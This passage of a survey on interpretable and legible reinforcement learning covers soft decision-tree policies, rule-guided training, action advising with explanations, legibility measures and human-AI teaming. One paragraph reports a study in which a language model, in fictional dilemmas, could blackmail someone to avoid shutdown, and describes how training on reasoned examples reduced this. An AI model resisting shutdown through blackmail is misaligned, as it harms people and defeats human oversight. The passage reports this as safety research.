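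Training adjusts the tree's weights, thresholds, sharpness and leaves. The tree can also grow. The agent keeps a deeper copy of the tree that adds a random check with two random leaves below each original leaf. When the new leaves become clearly more decisive than the original leaf, they replace it.

### What the head start is worth

Silva and Gombolay first wrote the rules themselves. Starting with the rules made little difference in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, where the average reward was 449 with the rules and 401 with random starting weights. In a lunar landing task, the averages were 86 and 55, and in a small StarCraft II battle, where three units hunt for enemies, they were 8.9 and −1.3.

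The largest difference was in the full game of StarCraft II, which Silva and Gombolay had simplified to 44 high-level actions. The table shows how often the agent beat the game's built-in opponents.

| Opponent | ProLoNet before training | ProLoNet after training | All other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% | 0% |

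Two of the other agents had access to the same rules. Early in training, one imitated the actions the rules would choose, while the other started with the tree's structure but had to learn the checks from scratch. According to the paper's description, the agents that never won also include one that followed the rules exactly as written. If so, softening the rules changed how the agent played before it learned anything.

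In a second experiment, 15 people with no training in the method, mostly computer science students, wrote rules for two drones that had to follow two spreading wildfires. In about 45 minutes, they built decision trees from ready-made checks such as "If Fire 1 is to my west". The reward was minus the distance to the fires, so scores closer to zero are better. Before training, the participants' agents had a median score of −23, compared with −87 for agents that started with random weights. Training improved the medians to −7.9 and −52, so the randomly initialized agents still scored worse than the participants' agents had before training.

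This task suits rules unusually well because the drones' inputs are already distances and yes-or-no facts that people can name. A robot that steers by camera has no input for "row", so someone would first have to add one. The method handles only separate actions such as "left" and "up", not a continuous steering angle.

### Can anyone still read the tree?

Silva and Gombolay compared the networks after training with their starting points and found that the weights, thresholds and leaves had all moved away from the expert's. They didn't test whether people could still read the trained networks.

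Suppose, for example, that training has shifted the node in the warehouse rule so that it compares 0.8 × row + 0.3 × column with 6.1. In the sixth row of the middle column (column 5), the sum is 6.3, so the robot now turns left one row early. On the next square the sum is only 6.0, so it goes up and then finishes along the top row. The trip still takes ten moves, but anyone who uses the expert's original rule to predict the robot's path will get two of them wrong.

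A program can turn a soft tree back into crisp rules. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) keep only the input with the largest weight in each check and divide the threshold by that weight. They also keep only the most likely action in each leaf. For the warehouse node, this gives "if your row is above 7.6, go left". The grid has seven rows, so a robot following this rule would drive to the top and never turn.

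Something similar happened in their lunar landing task, where converting the soft tree to a crisp one lowered the score from 97.9 to −88. In the other tasks, the crisp tree did almost as well as the soft one at balancing a pole (499.5 against 500) and somewhat worse at tracking wildfires (−36.4 against −32.0). These trees had started from random weights rather than an expert's rules, but the conversion would be the same for both.

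Silva and colleagues also asked 15 people to work out by hand what policies would do in the pole task. People were faster with a crisp tree or rule list than with a simplified neural network, and rated the tree and the list easier to use. But nobody traced a soft tree, which was the version that could land in the lunar landing task.

Crisp trees can also be too big to follow. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, try small cuts to a tree and rerun the policy after each one to measure how much reward the simpler tree still earns. SYMPOL, a method in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), avoids soft trees by training the crisp tree directly, so people read the same policy that earned the reward.

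### Keeping the rules separate

Later methods differ in where they put the rules, which affects how much of them an observer can still find. *HLG* (Chen and Cao, 2024) uses human rules only for situations that people understand well, such as avoiding a trap. At each step, a switch selects either these rules or the agent's general policy. In one version, the agent also learns a correction to the rules' action, and a person limits the size of that correction. The limit should be small where mistakes are dangerous. Chen and Cao report that training in a grid world with lava was at least 25% more efficient than with a ProLoNet that had the same rules. An observer could in principle check which part is in control and how far the correction can move the action away from the rules. Chen and Cao say that their method keeps the rules interpretable, but they report no test of this.

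*BlendRL* (2024) mixes a set of logical rules with an ordinary network:

$$\pi(s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(s)$$

A language model, GPT-4o, writes the rules, and training adjusts how much each one counts. The rules stay readable, but they explain the agent's behaviour only when β, the weight given to the network, is small. For example, if the rules give "left" a probability of 0.2, the network gives it 0.9, and β is 0.7, the agent goes left 69% of the time. It therefore helps if people can also read what determines β. In the game Seaquest, agents that computed β from symbolic rules did better than agents that computed it with a network.

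The rules are hardest to find when they act only through training. *SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) adds logical statements to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. One statement requires a move with a higher expected immediate reward than another to have a higher action value too. This is only a rule of thumb, since action values also include later rewards. On a five-by-five grid of shapes worth 1, 0 or −1, the logical additions significantly improved learning. But a rule in the loss leaves no node or sentence in the network, so an observer can't tell by inspecting the network how well the agent has learned the rule.

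### Advice with a reason attached

An expert can also give the agent its rules gradually, one reason at a time. *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to do this, designed for a teacher that is itself a trained network. The method first distils the teacher's policy into a decision tree by recording what the teacher does in many states and fitting a tree to the recordings, giving more weight to states where the worst action would lose a lot of reward. It repeats this for several rounds and keeps the best tree.

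Each piece of advice then consists of an action and the path of checks that led to it, such as "go left, because you are in the top row". The student adds this path to a tree of its own, which slowly comes to resemble the teacher's. At every step, one of three things happens:

- If a stored path fits the current state, the student may follow it, with a probability that shrinks as training goes on.
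- If no path fits, the teacher may give new advice, subject to a budget and one of the usual rules for timing.
- Otherwise, the student follows its own policy.

A student that stores just the action "left" can reuse it only on the square where it received the advice. If it also has the path, it can go left on any square in the top row, because being in that row is the path's only condition.

Guo and colleagues compared this with plain action advice in three simulated settings. In Pacman, the student did very well even with a limit of ten pieces of advice, because every game starts from the same position and the same advice kept applying. In Half Field Offense, a two-against-two football game, the explanations helped only slightly.

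The third setting was a search-and-rescue task with two agents, an engineer who has to clear rubble and a medic who can then treat the victim. In a building with 14 rooms, students given explanations reached the teacher's level in about 6,000 episodes. A competing method, which trains a teacher to choose when to advise, needed nearly 12,000, although Guo and colleagues could run it only once.

The student also uses the paths to decide when to reject advice. It rejects advice if the path tests something its own environment lacks, or if the student sees something the teacher's environment lacked. For example, if the teacher trained in a warehouse without stairs, "go up, because you are not in the top row" is bad advice for a robot directly below a stairwell. The student can recognise this because it has an input for the stairwell and the teacher's tree does not.

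The transfer experiment tested the second kind of rejection. A teacher trained in four rooms without rubble advised students in rooms that had it. When students came across rubble that the advised path didn't account for, they ignored the advice and explored for themselves. They learned the best policy within 10,000 episodes. Agents that started from scratch, or from a network already trained in the rubble-free rooms, didn't learn it consistently.

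These results all measure how well and how fast the student learns. Guo and colleagues designed the method with human students in mind, but they left the question of whether people can understand the explanations to future work. The student's tree would also be a poor guide to how the finished agent behaves. The tree records the teacher's advice, but over time the student relies less on that advice and makes more of its decisions with its own network, which may have learned different rules.

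Reasons also helped a language model that learned mainly by imitating written examples, unlike the agents above, which learn by trial and error. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the model on fictional dilemmas in which it could, for instance, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%, and examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model gave users thoughtful advice about their own dilemmas, worked as well on these tests and improved behaviour in a separate, broader audit more than the test-like examples did.

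### Pointing at what matters

People who can't state a reason as a rule can often still point to it. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a method for agents that learn from images. A trainer watches recordings of the agent, grades its actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that matter for the decision. Software can find and track the objects, so the trainer often only has to remove the irrelevant ones.

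The program then makes five copies of each marked image and blurs everything outside the boxes by different amounts. It applies the trainer's verdict to the copies as well as to the original. It also adds a penalty whenever blurring changes the agent's action values:

$$\text{penalty} = \operatorname*{average}_{i,\,a}\ \big|Q(s,a) - Q(s_i,a)\big|$$

Here $s$ is the original image, $s_i$ is one of its blurred copies, and the average is over all copies and all actions. Suppose the warehouse robot swerves because it sees the yellow tape on the floor, not the stairwell itself. If the trainer boxes the stairwell but not the tape, the tape is hard to see in the copies. If the robot assigns "left" a value of 6 in the original and 5 in a copy, the difference of 1 adds to the penalty, and training reduces the robot's reliance on the tape.

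Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a taxi game and four Atari games, using a program as the trainer. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND agents needed 35% fewer samples to learn a nearly optimal policy than agents trained on grades without boxes. In the racing game Enduro, EXPAND agents reached a score of 60 after 80,000 samples, compared with 120,000 for another method that learns from grades. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with boxes did no better than agents trained on grades alone.

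Three graduate students also trained agents to play Enduro, for up to 30 minutes per agent. They gave an average of 2,026 grades when they also marked boxes and 2,405 when they only gave grades. Marking boxes therefore took little extra time, and the agents that received them learned significantly better. The result is promising but preliminary, because the test had so few trainers and only one game.

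Guan and colleagues don't report measuring which parts of the image the trained agents relied on, though EXPAND's penalty for using unmarked regions probably changes this. They show that the boxes matter, because blurring whole images or cropping them at random didn't help. They also tried training an agent directly to match its own map of important regions to the human boxes. That agent didn't learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks, perhaps because matching the map conflicted with earning reward.

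The benefit also depends on what the trainer marks. In Pong, the simulated trainer drew boxes around the ball and both paddles, so the boxes would not discourage an agent from following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

### Finding rules in a trained agent

Experts can also contribute rules after training, by correcting what the agent has only partly learned. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called LEGIBLE.

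The method starts by recording 600 episodes of the trained agent and searching them for simple rules about which actions the agent takes or avoids. A rule has to be right at least 90% of the time and apply in at least 1% of situations. For example, one extracted rule was that a Pac-Man agent doesn't try to go north when there is a wall in that direction.

In the second step, the expert describes a symmetry of the task. In Pac-Man, rotating the whole situation by 90 degrees should rotate the correct action by 90 degrees too. The program uses this to derive matching rules for east, south and west. In the third step, it forces the agent to obey the new rules and compares its average reward with and without them. If the agent does significantly better with the rules, it evidently hadn't learned them for every direction.

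The warehouse robot, for example, might have learned never to go up into the stairwell but still sometimes go left into it. LEGIBLE would find the rule against going up, rotate it, and show that the rotated rule prevents falls.

Tappler and colleagues tested agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving environments, with five trained agents in each. Depending on the environment, between 5% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness. The paper's text gives the upper end as 24%, but its results list that figure for randomly generated rules. With a significance threshold of p = 0.05, a few useless rule sets would pass by chance, so the 5% in one of the highway environments is weak evidence. Random rules revealed more weaknesses than the expert's symmetries in three of the five driving environments. In Pac-Man, where rotation clearly applies, the symmetries did better than random rules in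 every level.

The program then combined several successful rule sets and enforced them all. The table gives the average reward in four of the environments.

| Environment | Trained agent | Trained twice as long | With enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 |
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,591 | 1,552 | 2,014 |
| Highway, fast version | 48 | 74 | 194 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

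In Pac-Man, doubling the training had almost no effect, while adding a few rules raised the reward by about a quarter. More training apparently doesn't teach these agents a symmetry that a person can state in one sentence.

Despite the method's name, Tappler and colleagues didn't test whether people find the rules helpful. But the enforced rules have an advantage over a ProLoNet's because the agent can't change them. A rule that blocks an action works like a mask, so an observer can count on the agent never taking that action when the rule applies. The rules that the program only extracted are less reliable because the agent may break them up to 10% of the time. Neither kind covers every situation, and where no rule applies, the network alone determines the action.

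## How is legibility measured, and can an agent be trained for it directly?

When an expert gives an agent advice or rules, training usually still rewards only success at the task, so any gain in legibility is a by-product. Some researchers instead measure legibility numerically and train agents or plan their actions to increase it. Their results show how much legibility an agent can gain and what trade-offs this involves, providing a standard for judging claims that human guidance makes agents easier to follow.

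### Inferring the goal from the route

The usual measure of goal legibility starts from Bayes' rule. An observer has a list of possible goals and updates the probability of each one as the agent moves:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{path}) \propto P(\text{path}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

Here P(goal) is the probability assigned to the goal before the agent moves, and P(path | goal) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take this path.

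Suppose a worker thinks the warehouse robot is equally likely to be going to the loading bay (goal A) or the charging dock (goal B). If the robot first moves up, and that move is equally likely under both goals, the worker's probability for the bay stays at 0.5. If it first moves left, and that move has a probability of 0.6 under goal A and 0.2 under goal B, the probability for the bay rises to 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.75. A second move with the same likelihoods raises it to 0.9.

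The likelihoods have to come from somewhere. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, give the formula that Dragan and colleagues used in 2013, which assumes that robots avoid unnecessary cost:

$$P(\text{path}\mid g) = \frac{\exp\big(-C(\text{path}) - C(\text{rest})\big)}{\exp\big(-C(\text{best})\big)}$$

C(path) is the cost so far, C(rest) is the lowest cost of finishing the trip to goal $g$, and C(best) is the lowest cost of the whole trip. If each move costs 1, a path's likelihood depends only on how many moves it wastes. A first move left wastes no moves if the robot is going to the bay, but two if it is going to the dock, because it has to come back. The likelihoods are 1 and e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the probability of the bay rises to 0.88. After a second move left, it is 0.98.

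Averaging this probability over a trip gives a score for the whole route. Going left along the bottom row and then up scores 0.99. Going up the middle column and then left scores only 0.69, because the first six moves fit both goals equally well.

These two routes are equally long, but making the goal clear takes extra moves when the shortest routes to two goals start the same way. Suppose new shelves leave the robot two routes to the bay, one of 10 moves up the middle column and along the top, and one of 12 moves through a side aisle on the left. The shortest route to the dock also goes up the middle. On the shorter route to the bay, the probability the worker assigns to the bay stays at 0.5 for six moves and reaches 0.88 on the seventh. On the side-aisle route, it reaches 0.88 on the second move, five moves sooner, and averages 0.95 over the trip.

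The formula ignores how the robot reached its current square, which a person would notice. The cost of the path so far cancels out when the worker compares the two goals, so a robot that wandered around for ten minutes gets the same score as one that drove straight to the same square.

### Training for a clear goal

Faria and colleagues had earlier turned this kind of inference into a reward, in what they call a policy-legible Markov decision process. The designer writes one reward function for each possible goal, and the agent first learns the action values for all of them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting reward for an agent with goal $n$ as

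$$r_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q_n(s,a)\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(\beta Q_m(s,a)\big)}$$

where β sets how strongly a difference in value counts as evidence. On the open floor, a first move left starts a ten-move trip to the bay or a 12-move trip to the dock. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 3.87 for the first goal and 3.14 for the second. With β at 1, moving left then earns a legibility reward of 0.68, while moving up earns 0.5.

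The task's reward enters this formula only through the action values, and Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to guarantee that such an agent always reaches its goal. The formula also scores each move separately, without accounting for the earlier moves the observer has seen.

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, keep the task's action values and add a term for legibility:

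$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha \log P(\pi \mid s,a)$$

P(π | s, a) is the probability an observer assigns to the agent's actual policy π after seeing the action. The method also works for tasks without an end point, because the observer tries to identify a policy rather than a destination. It doesn't require retraining, since the designer adds the term to policies the agent has already learned. With α at 1, an action that leaves this probability at 0.5 loses 0.69, and one that raises it to 0.75 loses 0.29. The agent therefore chooses the clearer action unless its ordinary value is more than 0.4 below the other's.

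They tested this on an agent that travels through tunnels, avoids obstacles and earns reward for crossing patches of one colour. The simulated observer had to work out which of four colours earned the reward, so guessing would score 0.25.

| Weight on legibility (α) | Observer's probability for the true policy | Share of possible reward | Tunnels finished without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
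| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

The agent became more legible by steering around patches of the other colours. The drawbacks were fairly small up to a weight of 1, but at higher weights the agent hit more obstacles and gained hardly any more legibility. The probabilities are for single moves, so an observer who combined several moves would do better than the table suggests.

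### Does a clear leader help its teammates?

Taking a longer route can reduce the total number of moves if it reveals an agent's goal to another agent that acts on this information. Liu and colleagues describe two agents that must meet at an exit known only to the leader. If the leader takes the shortest route, its first five moves fit two exits equally well, so the follower trails behind and the two need 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can take a shortcut and the total falls to 16.

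Their method, active legibility, gives the leader a bonus for each move that brings the observer's belief closer to the truth:

$$\tilde r = r + \beta\,(D_{\text{before}} - D_{\text{after}})$$

D is the gap between the observer's belief and the truth. If D is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer assigns to the true goal, a move that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.75 earns a bonus of 0.41β. (The paper's formula compares belief and truth in the opposite order, which would make the gap infinite unless the observer were certain.) The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, but it is meant to change the final policy. Because later rewards count for less, the leader gains most by making its goal clear early.

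In a maze with four exits, a team trained this way scored 0.89, compared with 0.54 for the best of five other methods. Without the bonus, the follower identified the exit in fewer than 70% of episodes and took almost half the trip to do so. With heavier weights on legibility, it was right nearly every time and took about a quarter of the trip. But the team's score dropped sharply when the weight rose from 0.01 to 0.1, because the leader made its route clearer at the expense of the task. The benefit also depended on the learning algorithm. With SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, the bonus raised the success rate only from 15% to 20%.

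Faria and colleagues tested policy-legible leaders in two games. In the first, a leader and a follower had to collect six food items in an order that only the leader knew, and each item took both agents to pick up. Teams with a legible leader needed significantly fewer steps than teams with an ordinary one on five of seven grid sizes. The exceptions were the 5-by-5 grid (38 steps against 39) and the 8-by-8 grid (54 against 55). On the three largest grids, the follower identified each item about 8 to 17 steps sooner with a legible leader.

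In the second game, two hunters had to catch seven prey that ran away from them. Legible leaders cut the average number of steps from about 113 to 90 on a 10-by-10 grid but made no difference on larger grids. Faria and colleagues suggest that on a large grid, a leader that goes straight for its target gives the prey less time to cluster, which compensates for the leader being harder to read.

### What a clearer plan costs

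A program that already knows the rules of a task can plan a legible sequence of actions without any learning. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes one method, first presented at a workshop in 2021. An existing planner generates up to 200 different plans for the same goal. The program then scores each plan by how well an observer could identify the goal, averaged over its steps, and subtracts a penalty for length.

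The tests covered nine standard planning tasks, each with four candidate goals. Without a length penalty, the chosen plans were on average 1.54 times as legible as the lowest-cost plan and 2.09 times as long. A mild penalty reduced these ratios to 1.16 and 1.36. With a strong penalty, the plans were no longer than the lowest-cost ones but hardly more legible.

The averages combine very different results from individual tasks. When the observer saw every action, legible plans for stacking blocks scored 2.44 times as high as the most efficient plan but were 6.24 times as long. In such tasks, repeating a loop of actions can keep raising the score, though watching a robot stack and unstack the same block would probably confuse a person. In an intrusion-detection task, no plan was more legible than the most efficient one.

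### The observer is only a model

All these methods calculate what an assumed observer would conclude. In the tunnel experiment, this observer knew the agent's action values, which a warehouse worker would not know. In the team games, the followers were programs that inferred goals in much the same way as the leaders' training assumed.

Some work makes the assumed observer more realistic. Persiani and Hellström describe a rescue robot that detects obstacles missing from its commander's map. The commander could mistake a detour around one of these obstacles for a trip to another room, so the robot has to judge its route by the commander's map, not its own. They also simulated a delivery task, where the best plan was 3.08 times as legible as the most efficient one when the observer saw everything, but only 1.70 times as legible when the observer missed a fifth of the actions and details.

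In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) let the agent take into account what the observer can see. A robot might choose an aisle, for example, because the worker observing it has a clear view of that aisle. For legible behaviour, they reward the agent for bringing the observer close to certainty about its true goal. For explicable behaviour, which matches what an observer would expect, they penalise the agent according to the probability the observer assigns to it acting at random.

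But these formulas still rely on the designer's assumptions about what an observer believes. A worker may suspect a destination that isn't on the list, or think the robot went left to avoid a puddle. The robot would then score well on legibility even though the worker misread it.

Some evidence suggests that the theory works with people. Persiani and Hellström cite a 2015 experiment by Dragan and colleagues in which participants had to act on their prediction of a robot arm's goal. Legible movements made the collaboration more fluent, and people preferred them to the most efficient movements. This result is encouraging for arms that reach for objects, but none of the newer studies above tested whether people find the agents clearer.

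### Rewarding predictable behaviour

Predictability concerns the next move and not the goal, so it needs its own measure. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train an agent to maximise

$$\text{expected discounted reward} - k\,\bar h$$

where $\bar h$ is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next state given the current one. In a state where the possible next states have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, this uncertainty is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It is 0 if the robot always moves to the same square and 0.69 if two squares are equally likely. If the robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the stairwell when it drives past, the uncertainty is 0.33. The penalty therefore discourages that route even if falling costs nothing.

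An agent doesn't know these probabilities, so Predictability-Aware RL trains a second network to forecast the next state and estimates the uncertainty from its errors. It also simplifies the penalty by counting only the environment's randomness, not the policy's. A robot that tosses a coin between "left" and "up" at every square of a dry floor would therefore receive no penalty, although nobody could forecast its route. The paper proves that a deterministic policy that minimises the simplified penalty also minimises the true entropy rate, but the penalty itself does not discourage random choices.

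In a simulated highway, agents with the penalty drove more slowly and stopped overtaking. With $k$ at 1, they earned a reward of about 0.71 per time step, compared with 0.77 for the same algorithm without the penalty. But their episodes lasted longer, so their total reward was higher, 20.9 against 18.9. In a roundabout, the agent with the lowest entropy rate earned 18.0, while the best agent earned 29.3. The other cars made the roundabout hard to predict, so the agents reduced their uncertainty by driving through it at a constant high speed, which a pedestrian waiting to cross might not find predictable.

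Jarne Ornia and colleagues define predictability for standard inference algorithms that learn from the agent's past states. Lepers and colleagues instead start from the observer's expectations, which come from assuming that the agent usually chooses good actions. At each step, the observer predicts the most probable next action, and the agent's penalty is the probability that this prediction is wrong.

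The two measures can give conflicting results. A robot that makes the same pointless detour on every trip has an entropy rate of 0, but an observer who expects sensible driving keeps losing the bet. The entropy rate is the better measure for a worker who has watched the robot for a month, and the bet for a visitor seeing it for the first time.

### Measuring readability without readers

Simulatability concerns how much work it takes to run a policy by hand, so it can be measured without a model of the observer's beliefs. Kohler and colleagues estimate this work from a computer program. They first distil a trained network into a simpler policy, such as a decision tree. The simpler policy plays the game, the network labels every state reached with the action it would have taken, and the simpler policy trains on these labels. Repeating these steps worked better than training the simpler policy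 on the network's own games, probably because a simple policy makes mistakes that lead to states the network never visits.

They then write the simpler policy out as a plain Python program, with every calculation in sequence and no shortcuts. They use the program's running time for one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Writing out every calculation is necessary because the software's shortcuts otherwise made small and large policies of the same type take almost equally long to run.

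A study that distilled about 40,000 policies found that no type was always the most readable. Judged by running time, trees were more readable than networks, which agrees with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. But networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. By both running time and size, the best compromise between readability and reward was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong. None of the simpler policies solved Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state.

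A program's running time and size don't measure most of what makes it hard for a person to understand. A computer multiplies by 30.83 as easily as by 2, and runs just as fast whether an input is named "x17" or "distance to the stairwell".

### Does the simple version match the original?

A readable policy explains the original agent only if the two behave alike. The usual check is fidelity, the share of states in which both choose the same action:

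$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf{1}\{\pi_{\text{simple}}(s)=\pi_{\text{original}}(s)\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of test states, and the term in the sum is 1 if the actions match and 0 if they don't. All mismatches count equally. Suppose a simple policy matches the warehouse robot on nine of the ten squares along its route but turns left beside the stairwell. Its fidelity is 90% even though it falls on every trip.

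*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports both fidelity and reward for policies distilled from several trained agents. For one agent that landed a spacecraft, a decision tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward. Logistic regression, which calculates a weighted score for each action, agreed with the agent in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its reward. Qian and colleagues therefore treat reward as the main measure. That makes sense if the simple policy will replace the original, but a policy that earns nearly twice the agent's reward is clearly not an accurate explanation of that agent.

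High fidelity can also mean very little. In both Atari games tested, one of the trained agents took the same action at every step, so a rule with no conditions matched that agent's behavior perfectly.

Qian and colleagues also ran a study with 50 people, using one decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. Each of four questions listed values such as "Feature 12 = 15111.683" and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers, the response times and a rating of trust from 1 to 5, and present the results as charts. They didn't compare the tree with any other kind of policy, so the study can't show that the tree made anything easier.

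The questions test whether people can follow a tree, which is simulatability in its literal sense. Somebody could answer all four correctly without knowing what the features mean or whether Ms. Pac-Man is about to meet a ghost. The correct answer was the tree's action, not the original network's. The questions used a tree cut down to three levels, while the paper's fidelity and reward figures are for the full tree. Even if participants understood the short tree perfectly, the study didn't measure how closely that tree matches the network that plays the game.

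## Does human guidance make the trained agent easier to understand?

If advice, masks or rules make the trained agent easier to understand, people who had no part in its training should be able to predict its behavior better than that of an agent trained without this guidance.

### The ideal experiment

Suppose the warehouse trains twenty robots to reach the loading bay, ten with a supervisor's advice and ten without. It needs several of each because two robots trained with the same algorithm can settle on different routes by chance. It also makes sure all twenty end up equally good at the task, because otherwise the advised robots might be easier to predict only because they make fewer mistakes.

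Workers who didn't train the robots then watch one of them make a few trips, without knowing how it learned. Afterwards they see the robot in new situations and predict its next move. If they predict the advised robots correctly more often, guidance has made those robots more predictable.

Studies of explanation displays asked outsiders to predict an agent's moves, but they varied what people saw rather than how the agent had learned. The studies below compare different agents, but they use ratings, records of human games, or programs in place of people. None of them meets all the conditions, so their evidence is indirect.

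### What trainers think of their own agents

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, designed an agent to suit the people who teach it. A spoken instruction works like a push on an object. The agent moves in the advised direction and keeps going until "friction" has used up the push, then chooses its own moves again. The number of steps an instruction lasts is

$$S = \Delta t \times U$$

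where Δt is the intended duration in seconds and U is the number of steps the agent takes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with a duration of 2 to 8 seconds.

The agent also stores the advised action for every state it passes through while following the instruction. When it returns to one of these states, it repeats the stored action unless the trainer gives a new instruction, which replaces the old one. In all other states, the agent chooses its action by ordinary reinforcement learning.

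If the warehouse robot moves one square per second and each instruction lasts four seconds, a supervisor can teach it a complete trip by saying "left", "up" and "up". The robot drives four squares left and six squares up to the loading bay. On later trips it takes the same route without further instructions.

Krening and Feigh first tested the method with simulated teachers in a game where the agent has to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. Two instructions were enough to guide the agent along the shortest route, which took 10 steps, passed next to the radiation and earned 102 points. With four, the agent kept away from the radiation, took 12 steps and earned 100 points. An agent that only maximised reward would eventually switch to the shorter route, but this agent keeps to its teacher's route because stored advice takes priority over what it learns.

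Long-lasting instructions can also hurt learning. When a simulated teacher gave advice at random on 20% of steps, instructions that lasted five steps helped at first but later led to a worse policy. The agent kept following old instructions even after they had led it into a wall. Krening and Feigh argue that a person would notice this and quickly correct it, which is one of their reasons for testing such methods with people.

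In the user study, 24 people aged 18 to 62 each trained two agents by voice in the rescue game. One used Newtonian Action Advice and responded to "up", "down", "left" and "right". The other used policy shaping and learned from praise and criticism of its past moves. After training each agent, participants rated it from 0 to 10.

Participants found the Newtonian agent significantly less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent (p < 0.001) and more transparent (p < 0.001). They also thought it responded faster and performed better. The number of instructions they gave did not differ significantly between the agents.

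However, the Newtonian agent also earned more reward, needed fewer steps and took less time to train, any of which could have improved its ratings. Krening and Feigh point out that when participants explained their frustration, they didn't mention reward or training time, but things like feeling powerless or not understanding the agent's choices. But an agent that keeps failing at its task can also make its trainer feel powerless, so these comments don't rule out an effect of performance. The study also compares two kinds of human guidance, so it can't show whether guidance is better than none.

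"Transparency" also had a narrow meaning here. Participants rated how clearly the agent used their feedback, and a trainer can judge that without knowing what the agent will do in a new situation.

A trainer who has just told a robot to go left knows why it goes left, but a worker who arrives an hour later and didn't hear the instruction may not. Remembering the advice also helps the trainer predict the robot's moves on every advised square, but not on squares where the robot learned by itself.

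The trainer may find a route obvious that baffles everyone else. If the trainer taught the robot to swerve around a pallet that is no longer there, they will recognise the swerve as their own instruction, but a newcomer will see no reason for it.

Trainers can also change a move they don't like, which probably makes an agent less frustrating. A bystander can only predict what the agent will do, though someone who has watched it for a month may predict it very well.

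### Playing with an unfamiliar partner

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, tests how well people play with agents they didn't train. Players try to stack cards of each colour in the right order, for a maximum score of 25. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, and communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. A player therefore has to work out why the partner gave a hint.

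Agents that learn Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves often develop codes that their copies understand but people don't. The hint "red", for example, might mean "throw away your oldest card". An agent called SAD averages 24 points with a copy of itself but only 3 with unfamiliar programs.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two AI agents as partners for human players. SmartBot follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. Other-Play learned the game through a training method meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Each of the 29 participants played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

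The teams' scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure. They found the learned partner unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well, according to MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's news article about the study, *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*

A larger experiment in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the idea that people generally understand hand-written rules better than learned behaviour, which the earlier result might suggest. Each of 241 participants played four games with one agent and four with another. They then answered questions about each partner, and the researchers added up six of the answers to get a teamwork rating.

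Some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning, ahead of the rule-based agents. At the first level of this method, an agent takes a hint literally, as a fact about the cards. At each higher level, it assumes its partner plays like an agent from the level below. These agents learned without human games or hand-written conventions, so people can like an agent as a teammate even if its training used neither.

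SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings in this study. Siu and colleagues say that this largely agrees with the 2021 study, but people clearly preferred SmartBot in that study, so the preference may depend on the particular players or questions.

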